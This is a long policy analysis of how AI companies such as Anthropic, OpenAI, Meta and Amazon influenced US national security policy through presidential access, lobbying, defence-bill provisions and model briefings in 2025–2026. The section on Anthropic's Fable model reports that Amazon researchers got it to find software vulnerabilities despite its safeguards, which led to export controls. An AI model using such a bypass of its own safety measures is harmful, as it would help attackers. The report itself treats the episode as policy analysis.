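| What did the company ask for before the decision? | Zuckerberg's draft, which he sent round before the lunch | Amodei's call in September, then detailed proposals in November |
| Who received the request? | Huang, other executives and officials, then Trump | The public and Trump |
| Did the decision change afterwards? | Yes: Trump signed a text that did not exist before the state dinner | No |
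| Who else wanted the same thing? | Huang, and Trump, who favours self-policing | Altman and Musk |
| What would probably have happened anyway? | No new rules, and perhaps no written accord | No new rules |

Zuckerberg's influence on the wording is about as well established as anything in this field. His request came first, it reached the people who could act on it, and the final text has the form he gave it, apart from the officials' edits. Without him, the lunch might have produced only a photograph and general remarks, or a page written by someone else.

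It is much less certain that he changed what the government does about dangerous AI. Trump had rejected binding rules before he saw the draft, and the companies were already doing part of what they promised. At most, the accord may have prevented a stricter measure. The hacking incidents had put the White House under pressure, and the task force's remit covers possible steps by Congress, which gives that claim a little support. But Trump's speech that same morning makes it hard to believe that a stricter measure was close.

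Zuckerberg and Amodei wanted different things from Trump at the lunch, and the outcome on the slowdown probably reflects the fact that Zuckerberg brought Trump something he already liked. This is a better explanation than Amodei's unpopularity with Trump's supporters, which could explain the result but not why Musk's endorsement achieved no more. Musk sat at Trump's left, according to the seating chart that Trump posted. If closeness to the president were enough, the text should at least have mentioned a slowdown. The same explanation fits the task force, where the companies have no seat and the charter suits those that oppose regulation.

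The failure may not have been total. The line about turning the four steps into law is the only part of the accord where Amodei's wishes and Trump's policy differ, and Trump signed it. If Anthropic got that line included, it made a small gain, because it can quote the line to Congress later.

### When the direct route is worth taking

The main attraction of going to the president is speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to his signature in about a week, while Congress has argued about AI for years without passing a broad law. The president alone can settle a matter that several departments would otherwise dispute for months. Appealing to him works at least as well for blocking action. In May, the objectors needed only to raise enough doubt to keep Trump from signing.

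Agreements made this way are often weak, though. If Google missed every deadline on the December list, nobody could take it to court. Trump could lose interest in the accord, and his successor could ignore it without repealing anything. An unenforceable promise is close to ideal for a firm that wants to avoid regulation, but it offers almost nothing to one that will slow down only if its rivals must do the same, because any of the six could drop out.

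This route also depends on the president's favour, which can change. Zuckerberg criticised Trump during his first term, and Meta suspended Trump from Facebook and Instagram after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Five years later, Zuckerberg was drafting the president's policy. A company can therefore regain favour, but it could lose it again as easily. Firms without an invitation have an even harder time. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, August 2026) describes the discontent of developers who were not told the government's rules.

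Even the companies at the lunch did not rely on the president alone. Three days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. Trump can decline to regulate AI, but he can't stop a committee chairman from holding hearings on it or adding a clause to the defence bill.

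## Congress: lobbying, campaign money and the yearly defence bill

Companies must report their lobbying of Congress, so it leaves a fuller public record than meetings with the president do. Campaign donations and the texts of bills are also public. These records are easy to misread, though, because they show a lot of activity but little about what anyone asked for.

### How to read a lobbying disclosure

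Federal law requires a company that employs lobbyists to file a report every quarter. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client. Each report lists the client's name, a total sum and one or more issue codes from a fixed list, such as DEF for defence. Under each code, the filer briefly describes the subject and names the chambers of Congress and the agencies its lobbyists contacted.

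OpenAI's report for July to September 2026 is an example. The details below come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

| Item | OpenAI, July to September 2026 | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $1.53 million | How much went on each subject |
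| Subjects | Copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust protection for sharing information | Whether OpenAI was for or against a given proposal |
| Bodies contacted | Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments, the Small Business Administration | Which members or officials, how often, and what they replied |

OpenAI presumably wanted the antitrust protection, which would let competing developers exchange information with less risk of a lawsuit. "Safety oversight" is harder to interpret, since a lobbyist could have been asking for rules or opposing them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out that finding out which requires checking a company's public statements and policy papers. Anthropic's report for the same quarter is easier to check because it names particular bills, including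 the Kids Online Safety Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which deals with chip exports.

The Defense Department does not appear in either account of OpenAI's contacts, although OpenAI had agreed in the spring to supply its models for classified networks. OpenAI may have had nothing to ask for that quarter, or it may have had contacts that it did not need to report. The law covers contacts with only some executive branch officials, mainly political appointees, White House staff, generals and admirals. A supplier's engineers can discuss a model with a colonel or a career contracting officer all year without anyone having to report it.

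A consultant does not have to register as a client's lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for that client. A former official can therefore be paid to tell a company whom to call and what to say without registering, as long as someone else makes most of the calls.

### Spending through September 2026

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
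| Meta | $7.1m | $5.99m | $5.9m |
| Google (Alphabet) | $4.1m | usually over $3m | usually over $3m |
| Microsoft | $2.6m | at least $2m | at least $2m |
| Nvidia | $1.3m | $1.25m | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $1.97m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m | $1.53m |

The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology firms. The second-quarter figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae. The entries for Google and Microsoft after March are the usual levels that UA.News gives.

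The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. A likely cause of the gap is double counting. A company's total should already include what it pays outside firms, so anyone who adds those firms' reports counts the same money twice. Infobae attributed the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that can't explain it, because the method affects what a company reports and not how the reports add up.

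The companies are harder to compare with one another because they use different definitions of lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. Nvidia uses one from tax law, which also counts lobbying of state governments but covers fewer federal officials. The order of Nvidia and Anthropic in the last column therefore means little.

Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in the nine months, more than three times as much as Anthropic. These totals don't show how much went to national security, because each covers all of a company's lobbying, which for Meta includes children's safety and privacy. The second-quarter reports of OpenAI and Anthropic listed defence procurement alongside copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing, according to Stan, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the $3.17 million they spent went to each issue.

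Higher lobbying spending can reflect growing influence or trouble with the government, since a company on good terms with the government might need fewer meetings with lawmakers and officials. Anthropic spent a company record on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in the same quarter. It spent even more in the second quarter, when the government used export controls to hold back its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Between April and June, its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of both chambers as well as White House and Commerce Department officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

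### Counting lobbyists

For *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of lobbying disclosures for artificial intelligence, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, had worked on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Google 45 and Nvidia 28. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 30 organisations with the most. Companies and trade associations accounted for 82 per cent of all hirings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest.

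The search counted anyone who mentioned AI even once, so a hospital lobbyist who raised it at a single meeting counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that it also missed people who lobbied for a data centre under the heading "energy infrastructure". Some of the growth comes from relabelling. Truthout reported that defence contractors have at times renamed existing analytics, automation and targeting systems as AI. A lobbyist who sells the same product under the new name is then counted.

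Tanglis and O'Grady also write that the lobbying surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their evidence is only that lobbying grew while Congress passed no broad law. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, but most bills on any subject fail, including many that nobody lobbies against. To show that lobbying blocked regulation, one would need to find a bill that had enough votes to pass and then lost them.

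The defence industry had 259 of these AI lobbyists, working for 57 clients. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, had 35, more than Nvidia, a far larger company. Palantir had 16.

### The new defence firms and the old ones

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* separates defence lobbying from other lobbying. It examines nine AI firms that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a firm that had. The nine firms' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

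These sums are still small for the arms business. The Bulletin puts them in the millions, compared with hundreds of millions for the five largest contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman). It doesn't give a period for the comparison, so the figures are best read as a rough guide to scale. The five also receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money, so they have more to protect.

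Lobbying spending by the newcomers is growing faster, however. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026) reports an analysis by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. Dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up more than 60 per cent from a year earlier, while spending by the traditional contractors was flat.

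The Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion for work with the Bulletin's nine firms in the last fiscal year, or roughly $750 for every dollar they spent on defence lobbying. This ratio is almost no evidence of what the lobbying achieved. The journalists chose the firms because they, or companies they part-own, had won awards, so the sample leaves out any firm that lobbied just as hard and won nothing. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to buy AI. Measuring the effect of lobbying would require comparing firms with similar products that did and did not win awards.

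### What a contribution buys

In the first quarter of 2026, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, received $68,000 from the defence industry, and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, received nearly $130,000. Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026) says these donations included $7,000 to Rogers from Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, and $7,000 to Smith from Brian Schimpf, another co-founder. Each donation was the most one person may give a candidate for a primary and general election combined.

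Rogers and Smith also sponsored the SPEED Act, a bill to make Pentagon purchasing faster, as Anduril wants. They introduced it in June 2025, months before these gifts, so the gifts cannot have caused it. The gifts may have been a reward, or a way to stay on good terms with two people who already agreed with Anduril. Donations made before then could have played a part in the bill.

Political scientists have looked for an effect of donations on votes for decades and have mostly found little. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for what the donor wanted. Members voted mainly according to their party, their voters and their own beliefs. Such studies are difficult because donors prefer to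 give to politicians who agree with them, so a member who gets money from arms makers and votes for arms spending might have voted the same way without it.

The evidence for access is stronger because it comes from an experiment, which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had all given to campaigns, and told some of the offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors. In those offices, senior people such as the member or the chief of staff attended three to four times as often. Since the requests were otherwise alike, only the word "donor" can explain the difference. However, the donors were private individuals, not defence firms, and the experiment did not test whether a meeting changed a vote.

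Money may also influence the work members do in committee, beyond whom they meet and how they vote. In 1990 Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that money from interest groups was associated with more committee work, such as drafting and negotiating amendments, by members who were already sympathetic. This matters for defence because a member casts one vote on a bill of many hundreds of pages, while the wording of a clause depends on the few people who work on it. A company can therefore benefit from getting a sympathetic member to work on its amendment, without having to convert an opponent.

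William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, made a similar point about gifts to Trump's projects, telling Mother Jones that such money "always gets you an open door, so you can make your case" (*Defense contractors are pouring millions Into Donald Trump’s vanity projects*, 2026).

### The election groups of 2026

Most of the technology industry's election money went to super PACs, funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Tech Oversight put the total for the midterms at more than $190 million by the spring. Defence contractors gave $7.7 million to campaigns in the whole cycle, according to PaidForPolitics' *Defense* (2026), which used filings up to November 13. The two figures cover different kinds of spending, but technology firms clearly put more money into the election than defence contractors did.

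The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in defence start-ups, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI paid for much of Leading the Future, the fund that opposes candidates who would slow AI down. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and OpenAI employees backed a smaller committee with similar aims, the Guardrails Alliance. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That may be true of most of the money, but it is not true of Anthropic's gift.

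Defence was a side issue for the two camps, which fought mainly over whether there should be strict rules for AI and whether states may write them. National security came up chiefly as an argument in that dispute, since Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that would help China take the lead. A victory for one of its candidates would therefore not show what voters, or the candidate, thought about autonomous weapons. A fund can also inflate its win rate by backing people who are going to win anyway.

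The change of majority probably matters more for defence policy than any single race. Democrats won both chambers, so Smith is in line to chair the committee on which he is now the senior Democrat, and Schimpf's $7,000 may prove useful. Companies tend to react quickly to such changes. Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer found in 2016 that when members lost a committee seat because their party had lost seats in Congress, businesses with interests before that committee sharply cut their donations to those members.

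The new majority is also a risk for companies that concentrated on Trump. Mother Jones reports that Democrats want to use their subpoena power to investigate whether contractors had to give to the president's projects to get work. A subpoena could uncover dated requests for those gifts, which are missing from the current record.

### Six Senate hearings

Hearings are one of the few places where the public can read a company's arguments to lawmakers word for word. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the themes in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. People from the technology industry were the largest group of witnesses, but their exact share is unclear because the paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

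Leach found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are defending American values and heavy regulation would hand the advantage to China. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is the one that bears on national security, because it presents a commercial request for light rules as patriotic.

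Some of her examples are convincing. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. The order of events fits the claim that Blumenthal picked up the idea from industry, although he could have read it in a newspaper.

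In other examples, the senator spoke before the witness he appears to echo. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Senator Chris Coons also warned at the first hearing that China was building AI to strengthen its own political system, while the witness whom Leach quotes against the "Chinese model" of regulation appeared at the fifth. The senators may have got these ideas from companies earlier, or from the many officials and scholars who had described AI as a race with China for years, but the six transcripts can't show which.

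The study is also limited as evidence about defence, because the subcommittee deals with privacy, technology and the law and has no part in writing the defence bill. The industry's witnesses asked for different things, with Altman calling for some regulation and the IBM executive wanting it confined to specific uses of AI. The study is better evidence of how senators talked about AI than of what any company obtained.

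### Requests and results in the defence bill

The yearly defence authorization act attracts requests on every subject because Congress nearly always passes it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

A short clause in the yearly defence bill can have large effects. An amendment of fewer than 150 words to the act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract exempt from most purchasing rules. The Pentagon has since signed more than $100 billion worth of these agreements, according to the Bulletin.

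Congress granted the power to use these agreements before Silicon Valley made any of the requests that the Bulletin documents, so it was not responding to them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, praised the agreements to the House Armed Services Committee in 2018. A Palantir executive and a software coalition pressed senators on them in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025. The companies wanted the Pentagon to use the agreements more, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software.

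For the 2026 and 2027 acts, these were the main AI provisions apart from chip exports:

| Provision | Act | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws | 2026 | AI companies, Senator Ted Cruz, Trump | Left out |
| Faster Pentagon purchasing | 2026 | Old and new defence firms, Rogers, Smith, Hegseth | Enacted in part |
| Reports to Congress when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons | 2026 | Members of Congress | Enacted |
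| Human authorization for lethal force, and no domestic mass surveillance with AI | 2027 | Senator Elissa Slotkin in her own bill; policy groups seek similar limits | Not law |

The industry's clearest defeat was over the proposed ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove an earlier version from a budget bill, and Republican leaders then tried to add it to the defence act. *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (Fakti.bg, 2026) noted that the companies failed to persuade Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order gave the companies part of what they wanted, but it is weaker than a statute because a president cannot simply cancel state laws.

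Defence firms did better with purchasing reform. Congress made Pentagon buyers responsible for portfolios of related projects instead of single programmes, so they can shift money and schedules more easily. The firms had asked for this flexibility for years, and so had the Pentagon. Donald Rumsfeld complained as defence secretary in 2001 that purchasing rules were driving businesses away, and Hegseth was already cutting them in 2025. Company lobbying may have affected the details, but the Pentagon would probably have sought looser rules without it. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight told Military Times that donations do not translate directly into contracts, and he suggested looking at the general push for deregulation instead.

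The 2026 act also places some limits on weapons, including two listed in an article on military AI reposted by SoylentNews (2026), a discussion site. The Pentagon must inform Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act treats decisions on targeting and launch as "inherently governmental", which would keep contractors from making them. Neither provision stops the Pentagon from using an autonomous weapon, though the reporting duty gives members of Congress information they could use to object.

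Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further, barring the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI for mass surveillance at home. She introduced it in March 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the same two uses. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to write robust limits on military AI into the 2027 defence act, whose final text is still under negotiation.

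If the act bans these uses, it will be hard to tell how much Anthropic contributed, though many people will call the ban its victory. Anthropic wanted the two limits first, and its dispute probably put them on the agenda. But Slotkin had her own reasons for the bill, and civil-liberties groups and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI wanted similar rules. A draft or letter showing who supplied the wording would be the most useful evidence. If negotiators leave the limits out, responsibility will be just as hard to assign, because the Pentagon has opposed such conditions in its own contracts and could argue against them without any company's help.

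## Officials: model tests, briefings and written comments

Officials can make many decisions about AI and security without a vote in Congress, such as which models an agency may use, what they expect a developer to do before releasing a model and whether an export needs a licence. To make these decisions, they need to know what the newest models can do, and the company that trained a model usually finds out first.

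### Why officials depend on the companies

A developer can test a model for months before outsiders hear of it. It can also run the model without the safeguards placed on the public version, which is the best way to measure the model's full abilities. An official who waits for the release gets the restricted version on the same day as everyone else, including foreign intelligence services.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is the government's main tester of commercial AI models. In August 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI's staff can check what a developer tells them about a model, but they can't test one that the developer hasn't shared or released.

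A company can change policy by giving an official information, even if it asks for nothing. It can also keep quiet about a model's ability, and few outsiders would notice. Some suppliers must brief the government on risks under their contracts, and some officials later join the companies, but companies and officials share much of this knowledge in ordinary meetings.

Judging this kind of influence requires separating the effect of a fact from the effect of the company that supplied it. If officials would have made the same decision after learning the fact from a university or their own tests, the company mostly affected the timing. Otherwise, its reputation, wording or choice of whom to tell also mattered.

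### Mythos: from a warning to an executive order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a group of technology and security firms (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The firms were to use its hacking skills to repair their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also briefed senior officials at CAISI and at the agency that protects civilian networks, according to *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (Forecast International, 2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026).

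Much of the government wanted Anthropic's Mythos model. The intelligence agencies hoped to use AI to find weaknesses in networks, a person familiar with their thinking told Defense One (2026). The Energy and Treasury Departments pressed for access so they could protect the power grid and the financial system, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*, which drew on Axios. One official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to get the government to listen. The company did have a motive, since the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk a month earlier and it needed allies elsewhere in government. But the danger was real, as its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

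The warning also weakened Anthropic's control over its own product, because it gave officials a reason to want a say in who used it. In late April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos, and the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that officials worried about security, and that some feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own work.

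Anthropic kept talking to officials, briefing the chief information officers of federal agencies on May 7 and 8 and a House committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, weeks after technology billionaires had persuaded him to postpone one. Under the order, developers may give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. On the same day Anthropic extended Mythos to about 150 more organisations, twice the number that the White House had resisted in April. The company credited weeks of collaboration with the government and others, but it is not publicly known what changed the officials' minds.

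Anthropic's warning clearly affected the order's timing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reported that the administration's work on AI security sped up after the warning. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If that is right, officials would have faced the same ability from some developer by about November. Anthropic may also have affected the order's content, because the "trusted partners" look a lot like the members of Project Glasswing. But security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public, so officials could have had the idea without Anthropic.

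### Fable: withdrawn three days after its launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block most hacking-related requests. On June 10 the company called for the government to have power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days later, the government used export controls to impose something close to such a block on Fable.

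Amazon's researchers got Anthropic's Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan (2026), citing several media accounts, reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

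Anthropic and the administration disagree about almost everything else that happened that day. The table draws on Axios, Nolan, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and congressional testimony that S&P Global (2026) reported.

| Point | Anthropic and people close to it | Administration officials |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the launch | It told the government several times and met no objection | No public answer |
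| Warning before the letter | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat | They had spent hours asking it to act |
| Anthropic's response | It explained that the bypass was narrow | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |
| Basis for the order | One report, on which officials gave only verbal evidence | The government's own assessment of the risks |

The last row matters most for judging Amazon's influence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said they did not need to. Kessler may be right that officials made an assessment, but they had less than a day to make it, and Amazon's call could have been the reason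 they did. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, the assessment behind the order was probably hasty.

The technical finding alone does not explain the decision. Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was out of proportion. Officials told Axios that they were not worried about other models because none was as capable as Mythos. That distinction is reasonable, because a small hole in the most capable model's safeguards could be a sign of larger ones.

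The source's identity also mattered. David Sacks described the source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. If a student had posted the same prompts online, the matter would probably have gone to Anthropic's security staff, not the cabinet. Anthropic's word counted for less after months of conflict with the administration, although Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI's experience gives his denial some support. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, at the government's request, to partners the administration had approved.

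Amazon's aim is much less clear. It builds competing models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so a shutdown hurt it too. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a question and may not have requested anything. Its report almost certainly determined when the order came, but nobody has shown that Amazon asked for one.

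Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

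Anthropic got its product back after 18 days, but it had less influence on the government than the government had on it. The company had wanted Congress to create a transparent process for blocking unsafe models. Instead, the government imposed export controls through a private letter to Anthropic alone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented.

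### The weaknesses in cryptography

Officials, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on the main facts of the December 2026 cryptography disclosure, which makes it easier to judge. On December 5 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public, and they are keeping their methods and the names of the algorithms secret.

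The National Security Agency (NSA) had already acted on December 2, urging operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that should withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The reassurance from the task force's December 3 meeting also shows that the government had assessed the findings before the companies made their joint statement.

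The NSA was probably responding almost entirely to the discovery itself. Two companies found weaknesses independently, a second government confirmed the discovery, and the NSA employs mathematicians who can check such results. The agency had also been telling the operators of these networks since 2022 to move to the new standards, so its guidance sped up an existing policy. It would probably have given the same advice if a university had made the discovery.

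The companies did control the order in which people found out. By telling the government first, they gave it time to advise its own networks before attackers knew there was anything to look for. Neither company is known to have asked for anything in return. Both brought forward their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the danger seriously. They may still benefit later, because the NSA now has a strong reason to stay in close touch with both in case they find something worse.

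### The confidential testing framework

Trump's June order left the details of model testing to a framework that officials had to finish by August 1. In early July they were negotiating with the companies over voluntary standards for new models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). This gave the developers a chance to shape the tests their own models would face.

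Officials met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not reveal what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss the framework on August 4. The next day, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working together on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had complained about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

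There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed test of hacking or biological skills could help an attacker. But the secrecy stops outsiders from comparing the companies' requests with the final text, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI got a test weakened in July.

It is also doubtful that the arrangement is fully voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure in the June order. After the action against Fable, one person told Axios that the United States had "a de-facto licensing regime". A company that hands over its model early may be doing so to avoid what happened to Anthropic.

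The companies complained that the government treated reviews inconsistently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the complaint and proposed an independent regulator in which the companies would have a significant say. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under government supervision. The Straits Times noted that this resembled a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had met policymakers in Washington in July. Hassabis may well have influenced Bessent, but Bessent had spent his career in finance and would have known about the brokers' regulator anyway. The accord that Trump signed in September did not create such a body and let each company hire its own auditor.

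### Comments on the AI Action Plan

Companies can also write to officials in public. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent theirs in March, and the government published *America's AI Action Plan* in July. On four security points, the requests compare with the plan as follows:

| Subject | Requests in March 2025 | The plan in July 2025 | Who else wanted it |
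|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for security risks | Anthropic: a stronger federal testing institute. OpenAI: voluntary cooperation with a redesigned one. Google: narrow tests by a developer's home government | CAISI to test frontier models together with developers | The previous administration, which began the tests |
| Protecting models from theft | Anthropic: closer contact between developers and intelligence agencies | Security agencies to help developers against hackers and insiders | The security agencies |
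| Chip exports | Anthropic: tighter controls. Google: lighter burdens on American cloud firms | Stricter enforcement, but also more exports to allies | Members of Congress, who had proposed location checks on chips |
| Government use of AI | All three: faster adoption | Faster adoption, including in defence | The White House, which had issued instructions on this in April |

All three companies would score high on preference attainment, but most of these measures had other supporters or were already under way. The companies most plausibly had influence on testing. The testing institute was in danger in early 2025, when news reports predicted heavy staff cuts and the new administration distrusted programs with "safety" in their names. Three leading developers then asked for some form of federal testing, and in June the Commerce Department kept the institute but gave it its present name. The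 companies' support may have helped to save it. The case would be much stronger if there were a memo from that spring in which an official cited their letters.

The companies also appealed to rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google describing a global competition that policy would decide. But the administration already held this view. Trump had ordered the plan in January to secure American dominance in AI, and Vice-President J.D. Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" in February. If companies persuaded officials of this view, they did so years earlier.

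Anthropic also used the threat from China to argue for tighter controls on chips, while OpenAI used it to argue for relief from state laws. Officials who agreed about the threat still had to decide which policies to support.

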